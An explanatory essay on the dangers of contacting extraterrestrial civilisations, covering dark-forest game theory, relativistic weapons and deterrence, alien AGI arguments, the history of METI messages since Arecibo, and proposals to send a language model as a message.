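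Radio astronomers also listened for transmissions from the interstellar object 3I/ATLAS. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (2025) reports that a search between 1 and 12 gigahertz found no credible artificial signal, and that there is no evidence that any interstellar object is artificial. The paper argues that such searches are still worthwhile because a probe is plausible and few interstellar objects are known. The searches are also fairly sensitive because, as *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (2025) notes, telescopes can detect much weaker transmitters at the distance of a planet than at the distance of a star. However, they cannot rule out a probe that isn't transmitting.

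Some of the public confusion came from a rating in *The Loeb Scale* (2025), which grades interstellar objects by how anomalous they are. It put Borisov at level 0 and 3I/ATLAS at level 4, partly because of the latter's apparent size and lack of gas. Level 4 means that the object deserves a documented plan for further tests. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* stresses that the levels are not probabilities.

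Even if it had been a probe, human transmissions could not have brought it here. It approached at about 60 kilometres per second, and at that speed the trip from the nearest star takes some 21,000 years.

To tell a probe from a comet, astronomers would need evidence that gas and ice cannot easily produce. Vidal and colleagues list odd trajectories, spectra, colours and shapes, and bare metal should also be detectable from how it reflects light. Escaping gas also accelerates comets, so astronomers would have to show that an object's acceleration was too strong for the gas they could see. A narrow-band signal or a change of course towards a planet would be much more convincing.

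A probe could be disguised as a comet. Hibberd and colleagues mention Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which a human spacecraft enters an inhabited system under a false crust and gives off gas. If the disguise were perfect, the probe would be one of those that Freitas thought we could never find. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu exclude such cases from science because no observation could count against them. But to stop in the Solar System, a disguised probe would have to brake by 60 kilometres per second, which no comet does.

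## A first strike against a civilisation that reveals itself

A first strike would be a reaction to us, whereas an expanding front, a harmful broadcast or a dormant probe could endanger us even if humans never sent a message. The attacker might destroy humanity as a precaution, even if it wanted nothing from Earth and bore us no ill will.

### The argument in Liu Cixin's novel

The best-known version of this fear comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, which compares the universe to a forest full of armed hunters trying not to make a sound. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Naudé (2023) quotes the novel's rule that a hunter who finds any other life must "open fire and eliminate them".

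Liu starts from two axioms: survival is the first need of every civilisation, and civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. He adds a "chain of suspicion", in which no civilisation can verify what another intends, or what the other believes about the first one's intentions, because messages between stars are too slow and too easy to fake. His last premise is a "technological explosion", in which a backward civilisation can leap ahead in less time than it takes to exchange messages, so a neighbour that is harmless today may be deadly by the time anyone checks. He concludes that a civilisation should stay silent and destroy any other it finds.

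*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a case in which the last premise would be especially alarming. Time passes more slowly on a ship travelling close to the speed of light. At the speeds the paper considers, less than an hour passes on board for each year on a planet, so a rival could make a century of progress in four days of the travellers' time.

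In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou (2026) models the argument as a game and verifies the mathematics with the proof-checking program Lean. The two axioms are not enough to support the argument's conclusion, because peace could hold if civilisations could verify each other's intentions, if some power punished aggressors, if strikes nearly always failed, or if messages travelled fast enough for each side to reward the other's restraint. The argument therefore also depends on suspicion, sudden progress and how well the weapons work.

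### Striking or waiting

Suppose that two civilisations have located each other and that each can strike or wait. Let losing one's own civilisation count as −100 and launching a strike as −1. A strike by either side succeeds 80% of the time. If it fails, the target discovers the attacker and strikes back, again with an 80% chance of success. In Ou's model, these numbers give the following expected payoffs.

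| | The other side waits | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| We wait | 0 | −80 |
| We strike first | −17 | −17 |

The −17 combines the launch cost with a 16% chance of dying, because our strike fails one time in five and the return strike then works four times in five. If r is the probability that the other side will strike, we lose 80 × r on average by waiting. Striking is better when r is above about 21%, because 80 × r is then greater than 17.

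In general, if q is the chance that a strike succeeds, K is its cost and M is the loss from extinction, striking is better when

r > 1 − q + K/(q × M)

With the same costs, the threshold is 52% if strikes work half the time and 6% if they work 95% of the time. Fearing extinction more hardly changes these thresholds, because a larger M can at most remove the last term. If strikes worked half the time, a civilisation that valued its survival infinitely and estimated the danger at 40% would still prefer to wait.

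The payoffs assume that a successful first strike prevents the other side's attack, but between stars it often couldn't. If a neighbour 100 light years away fires as soon as it notices us, its weapon will be on its way long before ours lands. If half of all hostile neighbours would fire that early, the threshold in the example rises from 21% to about 35%, and if all of them would, a first strike is never worthwhile. A first strike helps only against a civilisation that is going to attack later, which is why the technological explosion matters so much to the argument.

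### The Hobbesian trap

A peaceful civilisation might still strike because it fears that the other side will, and the other side might strike for the same reason. Political theorists call this a Hobbesian trap. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, apply it to first contact. They start with a two-player game of the Cold War in which war is the "risk-dominant" outcome, meaning that attacking is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or not. The United States and the Soviet Union could talk to each other, but Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis doubt that we could translate an alien language at all. They infer that attacking first would be our risk-dominant strategy too, though they add that this conclusion "might be premature".

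Ou's model shows when fear leads peaceful civilisations to strike first. Suppose that 10% of civilisations strike no matter what and that the others strike only out of fear. If all the peaceful civilisations apply the 21% threshold from the example, none of them strikes. If 25% of civilisations were hostile from the start, all the others would strike at once. The argument that fear feeds on itself, raising the danger from 10% to 19%, then to 27%, and eventually to certainty, assumes that a peaceful civilisation's chance of striking equals the danger it sees.

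Even if the chance that another civilisation is hostile is only 10%, mutual restraint is just one of two stable outcomes. If peaceful civilisations expect each other to strike, they all have reason to strike. A civilisation with no idea what the peaceful ones will do might assume a 50% chance that they strike, which puts the total danger at 55%, well above the threshold. Striking is therefore the safer choice in the example, but it would no longer be if the success rate of strikes fell to slightly below half. Whether Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis are right depends mainly on how reliable a hypothetical weapon would be.

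The novel's advice to stay silent requires fewer assumptions than its argument for striking first. In Ou's model, hiding is better than broadcasting if some civilisations are hostile, if broadcasting makes detection more likely, and if extinction is bad enough to outweigh the benefits of contact and the drawbacks of hiding. Whether broadcasting makes detection more likely depends on how visible the Earth already is.

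In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated the trap with two civilisations whose technology grows at different speeds. At each step, one of them can attack, hide or do nothing, and an attack always destroys a weaker target within reach. When attacking brought neither a reward nor a penalty, about a quarter of all actions were attacks. With a reward, about half were, and with even a small penalty, attacks became rare.

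They then simulated a strong civilisation that expected a weaker one to overtake it. If it lost nothing by attacking, it always attacked. If each side would lose a tenth as much by attacking as by being destroyed, and the strong civilisation knew this and reasoned about the other's thinking, it never attacked. When it thought there was an even chance that the other side would lose nothing by attacking, it struck first in up to 23% of runs. The margin of error was almost 25 percentage points, so the simulation gives no reliable estimate of how often this would happen.

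Kuusela and Roy treat moral reluctance as the main deterrent to attacking, and conclude that selfish civilisations always create a warlike universe. However, their model defines a selfish civilisation only as one that loses nothing by attacking. Fear of revenge would also deter a selfish civilisation, but the model rules out revenge because an attack destroys the weaker side completely. It also leaves out the delays in observing and attacking, which are the main obstacle to a real strike.

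### A weapon close to the speed of light

The attacker would not need an exotic weapon, because any fast enough spacecraft is one. The kinetic energy of a mass m moving at speed v is

E = (γ − 1) × m × c², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

A 1,000 kg projectile travelling at 99% of the speed of light (γ = 7.09) carries 5.5 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, or about 131 gigatonnes of TNT. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) compares such figures with the largest nuclear weapon ever tested, at 0.05 to 0.06 gigatonnes, and with the world's nuclear stockpile, at an estimated 6.5 gigatonnes.

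The table shows what such a weapon could do from 100 light years away. The attacker sees its target as it was 100 years earlier, and the weapon then needs at least another century to arrive.

| Speed | Energy of 1,000 kg | Time between the society the attacker saw and the one it hits | Warning for a target that sees the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.11 gigatonnes | 1,100 years | 900 years |
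| 0.5c | 3.3 gigatonnes | 300 years | 100 years |
| 0.99c | 131 gigatonnes | 201 years | 1 year |

A civilisation that failed to detect the launch would have far less warning. Korhonen estimates that a telescope as sensitive as Hubble might detect the heat of a probe approaching at 12% of light speed when it was 10 to 20 times as far away as the Sun, half a day to a day before impact. If the probe were travelling at 99% of light speed, detection at the same distance would give only a minute or two of warning.

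The energy would be hard for us to supply but easy for an advanced machine civilisation. It is close to what humanity now uses in a year, but the Sun emits it in less than two millionths of a second. Killing everyone would be harder than it looks from these numbers. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs released very roughly 100,000 gigatonnes, as much as about 800 tonnes hitting at 99% of light speed, and many animals survived it. A careful attacker would send many projectiles and would have to aim each one at where its target will be in a century. Planets are easy to aim at because their orbits are predictable, but a ship or a space habitat with engines could have moved by then.

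### Korhonen's case for deterrence

Korhonen starts by arguing that an attacker faces a dilemma, because a target that could never do harm is not worth destroying and one that could do harm might retaliate. American planners also considered attacking a growing rival in 1954, when a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. The reasoning was that if war had some chance of breaking out every year, it would happen eventually, so it was better to fight it early. The government rejected the plan, partly on moral grounds and partly because some Soviet bombs would have got through.

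The dilemma leaves out targets that are harmless now but could become dangerous later, which are the ones a preventive strike is meant for. Korhonen's answer is the delay between observing a target and hitting it. An attacker 100 light years away that looks at the Earth in 2026 sees the Earth of 1926, and its weapon cannot arrive before 2126. It would plan its attack against a society with propeller aircraft, but the weapon would reach a society 200 years more advanced, which Korhonen expects to have settlements in space and perhaps its first interstellar craft.

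The delay would usually be longer. With a million civilisations spread evenly through the galaxy, the average distance between neighbours is about 200 light years and the delay is at least 400 years. With 100,000 civilisations, the delay is nearly 900 years. With only 100, neighbours would be about 9,000 light years apart, and the attacker's information would be 18,000 years out of date when its weapon arrived.

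The attacker would also have to worry about survivors, who could rebuild. Korhonen says that 5,000 people could grow back to 7 billion in little more than 700 years at 1% a year. Growth at 1% would actually take about 1,400 years, and 700 years would require 2%, but either is a short respite for an attacker that wanted permanent safety. The attacker could station machines in the target system to hunt down survivors, but that would make the operation much larger and more conspicuous.

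An attacker also cannot be sure that the target is as weak as it looks, because old technologies often stay in use long after better ones appear. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century raider who sees pleasure yachts off a modern resort and concludes from their sails that the defenders are no match for a war galleon. A powerful civilisation might even broadcast like a primitive one to draw out aggressors and destroy them.

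For an attack to go unpunished, four things have to go right. The attacker must identify every important target, hit them all, permanently destroy the ability to retaliate, and have no other civilisation nearby that is able and willing to punish it. Korhonen multiplies the four probabilities:

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no avenger)

If the attacker is 95% sure of each, the result is 18.5%, and if it is 90% sure, the result is 34%. Korhonen thinks this would deter most civilisations, because human nuclear powers seem to be deterred by the prospect of losing only 1 to 10% of what they have.

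The formula overstates the risk of retaliation because it assumes that every failed strike brings it. Survivors would still have to locate the attacker, build a weapon and decide to use it. The formula also leaves out the risk of not striking. If retaliation and an enemy's first strike would be equally fatal, an 18.5% risk of retaliation deters only a civilisation that thinks its neighbour is less than 18.5% likely to attack it. By the Cold War logic, a sufficiently paranoid civilisation that looks a million years ahead might think an attack much more likely than that.

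The delay makes a strike less likely to succeed, but it also gives a neighbour more time to become dangerous. Korhonen's argument is strongest when the attacker fears us only a little, and it does not cover an attacker that is irrational or that we could never hurt. The argument also supports a warning about our own spacecraft, because a human probe that accidentally hit an inhabited planet would look like an attack, and any civilisation there might decide it had to respond.

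### Witnesses the attacker has not detected

If there are two civilisations, there are probably more, and some may be watching. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike first, in interstellar and human conflicts, and found that ten assume all the parties are known. In one exception, Chao Yu (2015) keeps Liu's dark forest but argues that a civilisation that attacks reveals its position to more capable ones, so the safest course after finding another civilisation is neither to contact nor to attack it.

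Dam examines how much the decision to strike first depends on unknown civilisations. In one example, a civilisation is certain that its neighbour will attack at every opportunity. Over three steps, it can expect to survive for 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. But unknown civilisations might punish the strike, help the victim or destroy the neighbour themselves. Dam proves that striking remains the better choice under every possible belief about them only if the chance that any of them acts is at most 44.5%. This limit falls to 39.8% over seven steps and to 3.9% over about two hundred.

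This is a worst-case result. Above the limit, striking would be a mistake under at least one belief about the unknown civilisations, but not under many others. The same kind of limit applies to any argument for restraint, and Dam recommends neither striking nor restraint. In one example, striking is the better choice because it reveals the striker to a weak enemy, whose attack persuades a stronger enemy to use its only weapon elsewhere. The example is contrived, but it shows that taking witnesses into account does not always favour restraint.

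Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, consider witnesses who would rather attack a planet than punish an attacker. According to Dam's account, in one of their games many civilisations notice the same planet. Each gains v if the planet is destroyed, but a civilisation that fires loses c, so each hopes that another will do it. As the number of civilisations grows, the chance that at least one fires approaches 1 − c/v. If c is a tenth of v, that is 90%. The result requires that every observer benefits from the planet's destruction and that nobody punishes the attacker. Korhonen disputes both assumptions.

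The presence of many other civilisations as witnesses could also be reassuring. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) reply to the original Hobbesian trap that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest there were many others we had not seen. If all of them attacked on sight, neither our neighbour nor we would be likely to have survived. Something must therefore be restraining them, and if both sides understand this, neither needs to strike. But Jebari and Asker don't specify the restraint. It might be fear of witnesses, or it might be that nobody has noticed either civilisation yet, in which case the reassurance would no longer hold once one of them sent a loud signal.

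### Naudé's two arguments

Naudé argues that an alien artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would threaten humanity's existence. He thinks any advanced civilisation we met would probably be an AGI, and he gives two reasons to fear it.

One reason to stay silent is the dark forest argument, which Naudé models as a game. The Earth chooses whether to broadcast, and a civilisation that hears the broadcast can reply, stay silent or strike. Striking benefits the aliens by removing a possible future enemy, while replying or staying silent gains them nothing. They therefore always strike, and the Earth should keep quiet. This conclusion follows from the game's assumptions that contact has no value for either side, that a strike takes no resources and always works, and that nobody retaliates. Naudé mentions that an attacker would worry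 about giving away its position, but the payoffs leave out that risk. If striking carried even a modest risk of retaliation, the aliens' best move would depend on how dangerous they thought we were, as it does in Ou's model.

The other reason is what Naudé calls the Galactic Colonization Imperative. Planets have finite resources, natural selection may favour civilisations that expand, and a civilisation that stays at home may lose the space around it to an expanding one. He adds Bostrom's moral argument that each century of delay in colonising our region of the universe loses about 10³⁸ potential human lives. An alien AGI would therefore have an incentive to take the Earth before humans could spread into space.

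This danger is more plausible, since it needs only one expanding civilisation, but it is much less urgent. Naudé cites an estimate that we might meet such a civilisation in 500 million years. He also assumes that humanity is almost certainly not alone because there are so many planets. Sandberg and colleagues showed that this reasoning is unreliable when nobody knows how often life begins.

The two arguments are also hard to reconcile. A civilisation that occupies thousands of star systems would struggle to hide, and it would have little need to, because no single strike could destroy it. A civilisation that follows the colonisation imperative therefore becomes less like Liu's frightened hunter as it expands. The arguments could describe different civilisations, but that would leave unexplained why the colonisers had not displaced the hunters.

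Naudé concludes that humanity should develop AI faster, so that it can detect aliens and defend itself. The models of Hanson and colleagues suggest that the chance of an expanding civilisation arriving is below one in a million per thousand years. Even perfect defences, if built ten years earlier, would therefore avoid a risk of less than one in a hundred million. If rushing raised the risk from our own AI by more than that, humanity would be worse off. The dark forest argument makes this advice look even worse, because a sudden leap in technology is supposed to provoke an attack.

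Naudé concedes that both arguments may project human habits onto machines. He cites work suggesting that superintelligent machines might prefer to cooperate or avoid one another. He also cites the physicist Michael Lampton, who suggests that a civilisation able to make anything from local matter and information would have no reason to travel for it.

### Why a hunter would have waited

An ancient hunter, like a dormant weapon, would have had no obvious reason to let a living planet develop technology before attacking it. Korhonen calls such a delay "a deeply flawed strategy". A hunter might attack only technological civilisations because microbes are harmless and every attack risks exposing it. But if technology can advance explosively within a century or two, a hunter that waits for radio and then needs centuries to hit its target has chosen nearly the worst moment to attack. A weapon already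 stationed nearby would avoid the centuries of travel, but it would be a dormant berserker and would not need our messages to find us.

A civilisation that can accelerate a one-tonne object to almost the speed of light is also close to being able to send self-replicating probes. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would put machines around nearly every star, where they could prevent rivals from arising, leaving none to attack. A civilisation that stays silent and attacks others must therefore be able to destroy a distant planet but unable or unwilling to settle one. Korhonen describes a similar civilisation, confined to one star system and vulnerable enough to be afraid. Such civilisations may exist, but they would probably pass through this stage quickly or stay in it by choice.

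*Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) describes a version of this argument in which the prey need not reason strategically. If conspicuous civilisations tend to be destroyed, most survivors will be inconspicuous, just as camouflaged animals survive without choosing to be camouflaged. This could explain why we have not detected other civilisations. It still requires predators that find nearly every conspicuous civilisation before it spreads too widely to be destroyed, and that stay undetected while doing so.

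Finally, two civilisations might have no wish to fight. Baum (2010), in *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter*, argues that the outcome of a meeting can depend on the ethics of both sides as well as on their strength. A universalist civilisation, which values the lives of others as well as its own, would have a reason to spare us that the simple payoff tables leave out. Korhonen adds that even very unequal civilisations could gain from trade. But trade is a weak guarantee of peace when a reply takes two centuries and one side may be able to work out almost anything the other could tell it. Ethics is a better guarantee, but neither side can observe the other's from a distance, so the chain of suspicion remains.

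The risk of a first strike in the near future depends on distance. A civilisation that noticed our radio signals could attack within the next century only if it were within about 100 light years. If two other civilisations are placed at random in the galaxy, the chance that at least one is that close is about one in a million. For a message sent today to provoke an attack within a century, the civilisation receiving it would have to be within 50 light years, and the chance of that is about one in eight million. With a million civilisations in the galaxy, the chances of having one within 100 and 50 light years would be 41% and 6%. The chance of an attack would be close to these figures only if most civilisations in range were capable of a strike, ready to launch it and frightened enough to try.

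## Messages deliberately sent from Earth since 1974

Humans have already sent some messages that could provoke such an attack. The Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico sent the first in November 1974, and Scientific American's *The Arecibo Message, Earth's First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50* reports at least two dozen since, including an advertisement for Doritos. Only a few matter to the dispute over METI.

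### The Arecibo message

By 1974 engineers had given Arecibo's 305-metre dish a new surface and a powerful radar transmitter. Frank Drake, known for the Drake equation, directed the centre that ran the observatory. He invited more than 200 people to a ceremony on 16 November that ended with the transmission of a message to the stars.

The message was a picture made of black and white squares. It had 1,679 bits, according to the observatory's account, *The Arecibo message of November, 1974* (1975). Because 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, the only way to arrange the bits in a proper rectangle is 23 by 73. The bits form the picture when arranged in 73 rows of 23.

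The top row contains the numbers one to ten in binary. Below it are the atomic numbers of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and phosphorus, followed by the chemical formulas of the building blocks of DNA. Next comes a double helix with a rough count of its base pairs. Below that is a human figure, with the world's population of about 4 billion on one side and the figure's height on the other. The height is given in units of the signal's wavelength, which any recipient could measure. It is 14 wavelengths of 12.6 centimetres, or 1.76 metres. The last two drawings show the Solar System and the Arecibo dish. The Earth is drawn out of line with the other planets to mark it as our home.

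The telescope transmitted at 2,380 megahertz and shifted the frequency by about 10 hertz to distinguish ones from zeros. At 10 bits a second, the message took just under three minutes to send. People usually give the transmitter's power as a million watts, but *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, by the Russian radio engineer Alexander Zaitsev, gives the energy as 83 megajoules, which implies an average of about half a million watts. The dish concentrated this power into a narrow beam. According to Darling's *Arecibo message*, a transmitter sending equally in all directions would need 3 trillion watts to look as bright.

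Frank Drake had a month to write the message. His daughter, the journalist Nadia Drake (2014), recounts in *40 Years Ago, Earth Beamed Its First Postcard to the Stars* that he tested it on the astronomer Carl Sagan, who quickly understood nearly everything except the chemistry, which biochemists then read almost immediately. In an earlier test, in 1961, Drake sent a 551-bit picture to the handful of people who had attended a meeting on extraterrestrial intelligence, and only one of them decoded it. The readers in both tests had the advantage of already knowing what a human being looks like.

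### Why it was a demonstration

Donald Campbell, who worked at Arecibo at the time, later called the message "strictly a symbolic event, to show that we could do it" (TerraDaily, *SETI Call To ET Celebrates 25th Anniversary*, 1999). It was meant to draw attention to the new transmitter. In 1962, Soviet scientists had similarly marked the completion of a radar by bouncing the Morse code for "Lenin" and "USSR" off Venus.

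The choice of target supports Campbell's description. Drake picked M13, a cluster of more than 300,000 stars, because the dish could hardly be steered and M13 would be overhead during the ceremony. Most accounts put it 25,000 light years away, although *Colloquium* (2026), a review of Arecibo's radio astronomy, puts it at about 22,000. A reply would therefore arrive 44,000 to 50,000 years after the message was sent.

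Accounts differ on whether M13 will still be in the beam's path when the message arrives. TerraDaily's article says it will have moved well out of the way, while Frank Drake said it would move by only a fraction of the beam's width. Even if the cluster stood still, the message would miss most of its stars, because a dish of that size at that wavelength produces a beam only 10 to 12 light years wide at M13's distance, and the cluster is about 150 light years across.

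In *We sent a message to aliens 50 years ago* (Rosa-Aquino, 2024), the astrobiologist Abel Méndez estimates that the signal will reach at least four other stars on its way within its first 500 years. The nearest is 395 light years away, so no answer could arrive before 2764.

Arecibo never repeated the message, so anyone listening there would have only one chance to receive it. The format also had no protection against errors. If a recipient lost one bit, the remaining 1,678 would factorise only as 2 × 839, which would not suggest a picture.

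### Ryle's protest

Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote to Drake that it was "very hazardous to reveal our existence and location to the Galaxy", since any creatures out there might be malevolent or hungry. *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars* (Penny, 2013) shows that Ryle had worried about this before. In 1967 his group at Cambridge found regular radio pulses, which came from spinning neutron stars but which the group could not explain for a few weeks. Ryle suggested, half joking, that they burn the records, because people would want to send a signal back and any aliens might be looking for a planet to occupy.

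Drake replied that it was too late to worry, because television, military radar and spacecraft commands revealed our presence every day. How far those signals carry is a separate question. According to Darling, in *opposition to CETI*, Drake added that warlike civilisations destroy themselves before they learn to travel between stars. That argument would not cover a machine that survived its makers' wars.

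Bernard Lovell, the head of the Jodrell Bank observatory, wrote to the International Astronomical Union in 1976, apparently after Ryle and others had approached him. He asked whether astronomers should alert the world's governments. The union consulted Drake, who had sent the message, and decided to do nothing. Many accounts say that Ryle himself asked the union to condemn such messages, but Penny reports that neither Ryle's archives nor the union's contain a letter making that request.

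Ryle's fear was exaggerated for this message, since nothing it provoked could arrive before the 28th century. His better objection, made in a 1977 letter, was that no single group of scientists in one country should send powerful signals to other civilisations without international discussion. There had been no such discussion, because only the organisers of the ceremony knew about the message in advance. The American diplomat Michael Michaud also argued that the message was a political act more than a scientific experiment, and *Too Damned Quiet?* agrees.

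### Messages to nearby stars

*SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space* (2019) recounts that Soviet and Russian researchers only listened for signals until the late 1990s. Zaitsev then began transmitting from a 70-metre planetary radar dish at Evpatoria in Crimea. Its transmitter was weaker than Arecibo's, but he aimed at individual stars within about 70 light years and transmitted for hours. His first message, Cosmic Call 1, took sixteen hours over four sessions and used about a hundred times as much energy as the Arecibo message.

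The table lists the messages that were new in some way. The last column gives the earliest year in which a reply could arrive from the nearest target.

| Message | Sender | Dish | Target | Encoding | Earliest reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic Call 1 (1999) | Zaitsev and an international team | Evpatoria | Four Sun-like stars, 52 to 71 light years away | A 370,967-bit encyclopedia in an invented symbolic language | 2103 |
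| Teen Age Message (2001) | Zaitsev, with Russian teenagers | Evpatoria | Six Sun-like stars, 46 to 69 light years | A steady tone, then music, then 28 digital pictures | 2093 |
| Cosmic Call 2 (2003) | Zaitsev and an international team | Evpatoria | Five stars, 33 to 46 light years | Digital, with parts of all three earlier messages | 2069 |
| A Message from Earth (2008) | The social network Bebo, with Zaitsev | Evpatoria | Gliese 581, 20 light years | 501 messages from the public, in digital form | 2049 |
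| Message to Luyten's Star (2017) | METI International and the Sónar music festival | EISCAT radar near Tromsø, Norway | Luyten's Star, 12 light years | A tutorial in mathematics and science, with music | 2042 |

An attack could not arrive before a reply, since no weapon travels faster than light.

The psychologist Douglas Vakoch founded METI International, a non-profit organisation, in 2015 to design and send messages. On three days in October 2017, it transmitted to a star close enough that many of the people involved could live to see an answer. The message included a tutorial that started with material a recipient could learn from, whereas A Message from Earth had sent the public's greetings without explaining how to read them.

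A few replies could come sooner. Two Japanese astronomers sent pictures to the star Altair in 1983, and an answer could have arrived as early as 2017, but nobody has reported one. In 2009 the artist Joe Davis used the Arecibo dish to send the genetic sequence of a plant protein to three stars, one of them 12.5 light years away, so an answer from there could arrive in 2034.

These messages probably haven't changed the danger much. The five in the table went to sixteen different stars. If there were a million civilisations among the galaxy's 100 billion stars, and they were no more common around these sixteen than elsewhere, the chance that any of the sixteen had one would be about 1 in 6,000. This estimate leaves out more distant stars in the same beams, where the signal would be weaker. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'* (2011) describes Zaitsev's messages as "very unlikely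 to be detected" even at their target stars.

### How few people decided

Richard Isaacman, who helped Drake as a graduate student, told Rosa-Aquino that one 44-year-old man working on his own had created about 90% of the Arecibo message. He thinks anyone doing it today should involve a much wider range of people. Later senders asked more people what to say, and A Message from Earth held a public competition, but the senders and whoever controlled the dish still decided whether to transmit. MIT News' *ET* reports that Davis encoded his 2009 message on an iPhone.

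Dan Werthimer, a SETI researcher at Berkeley, objected after the 2017 transmission that 98% of astronomers and SETI researchers consider METI potentially dangerous and a bad idea. NASA Watch's *We just sent a message to try to talk to aliens* quotes the figure but cites no survey to support it. Even if the true share were half that, a small organisation would still have transmitted against the wishes of a large part of the field.

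Governments don't control every suitable transmitter. The anthropologist Kathryn Denning told Scientific American that people have probably sent messages that nobody else knows about.

### Plans and transmissions up to December 2026

The most detailed recent plan is *A Beacon in the Galaxy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022). It updates the Arecibo message with more mathematics and physics, pictures of the Earth's surface and an invitation to reply. It also includes a map of the Solar System's position relative to globular clusters such as M13. These dense, bright groups of stars are visible from most of the galaxy. A time stamp shows when the map was accurate.

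Jiang and colleagues calculated the best times of year to transmit from two observatories, FAST in China and the Allen Telescope Array in California, towards a part of the galaxy where they think life is most likely. Both observatories were built to receive signals, so they would first need powerful transmitters. Nobody has announced sending the message or set a date for doing so.

Arecibo also planned a successor to its 1974 message and launched a competition to design it in 2018. A team of Puerto Rican students won with a message for Teegarden's Star, 12.5 light years away. The telescope collapsed in December 2020. *The Last Arecibo Message* (Palencia-Torres, Quiñones-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) presents the winning design and calls its transmission "an open question".

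In May 2025 the European Space Agency transmitted a performance of *The Blue Danube* towards the Voyager 1 spacecraft to celebrate the agency's fiftieth anniversary. The transmission was meant for the public on Earth, as the Arecibo message mostly was. No new message designed for alien readers is publicly known to have been sent in 2025 or 2026, and no group has announced a firm date for sending one.

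### What a message should contain

Most designers start with pictures, because words and written numerals are arbitrary. Zaitsev wanted a message in three parts, each suited to a different kind of reader. The first is a tone, adjusted for the Earth's motion to keep its frequency constant, from which astronomers who received it could tell what the signal had passed through. The second is music, to convey emotion. He used the theremin, an electronic instrument whose nearly pure notes are easy to detect across interstellar distances. The third is digital information. *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2011) warns that more complex messages are probably harder to decipher.

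Designers also disagree about how much to reveal. The Arecibo message described our DNA, which some critics think a hostile reader could exploit. The students who designed its successor limited the information about humans to a figure, our average height and the world's population. But they also included a map of the Earth's place in the galaxy, which could help an attacker find us. A recipient of a directed signal already knows roughly the direction it came from, so the map matters most if the message is passed on or the beam contains many stars.

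In *Scientific American* in 2024, Franck Marchis of the SETI Institute and Ignacio López-Francos, a NASA researcher, made the much more ambitious proposal of sending a large language model, so that aliens could learn a human language and ask it questions about us. The recipients would not have to wait decades for each answer, and could ask about things the senders had not thought to include. Chorost (2024), in *The Visitor from Planet X*, suggests sending an AI's code and data because we cannot physically travel between stars.

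Their example is Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and takes up about 130 gigabytes. They say that quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely, could reduce it to a few gigabytes without loss of performance. That seems too optimistic. Four gigabytes would leave less than half a bit for each parameter, while the common four-bit method gives 35 gigabytes. A smaller model would fit in a few gigabytes, but it would contain less knowledge.

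Zaitsev calculated that Arecibo could send 1,000 bits a second over 70 light years to a receiver with a collecting area of a square kilometre. At that rate, sending even a 35-gigabyte model once would take nine years of continuous transmission, compared with 140 years to exchange a question and its answer. The time needed for an exchange grows in proportion to the distance, but the time needed to send the model grows with the square of the distance. Beyond about 1,100 light years, with the same equipment, sending the model would take longer than exchanging one question and answer.

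Hippke and Learned advise against ever sending code. The recipients could not be certain that our program was harmless, just as we could not be certain about theirs, so a cautious civilisation might delete a language model unread or mistake it for an attack. We also could not honestly promise that the model was safe, because we don't fully understand how such models work.

The recipients might also be misled. BGR points out that language models make things up, and aliens would have no other source for checking claims about the Earth. Marchis and López-Francos call their own idea "radical and potentially risky", because unfriendly aliens could misuse what they learned. A picture shows only what the sender chose to draw, whereas a hostile civilisation could question a model for centuries about our weapons, our computers and how we would respond to a threat, without our knowing.

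Both sides want the recipients to understand us, but they imagine different recipients. Marchis and López-Francos imagine a curious civilisation willing to run an unknown program, while Hippke and Learned worry about one as nervous as we would be. A sender who doesn't know which kind is listening could start with pictures and send the model only if somebody replied and asked for it, which would add about 25 years in the case of Luyten's Star.

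## How visible Earth already is, and what hiding would take

Drake told Ryle that our everyday signals had already revealed Earth. If he was right, neither sending a deliberate message nor staying silent would change the danger much. Whether he was right depends on how far those signals carry and how good the listener's telescope is.

### How far a signal carries

Engineers describe the strength of a beam by its equivalent isotropic radiated power (EIRP), the power a transmitter would need, sending equally in all directions, to look as bright as the beam does. At a distance d, that power has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so each square metre of the listener's telescope receives

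S = EIRP / (4πd²)

At twice the distance, the signal is a quarter as strong.

The listener also has to pick the signal out of noise from the sky and the receiver. A larger collecting area gathers more of the signal, and a longer observation averages out more of the noise. A narrower frequency channel admits less noise, provided that it is no narrower than the signal itself. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, combine all this in one formula for the greatest distance at which a telescope can detect a transmitter:

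d = √[ EIRP / (4π × SNR × SEFD) × √(τ/Δν) ]

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio the listener requires, τ is the observing time and Δν is the channel width. SEFD, the system equivalent flux density, measures the telescope's noise relative to its collecting area, so a more sensitive telescope has a lower SEFD.

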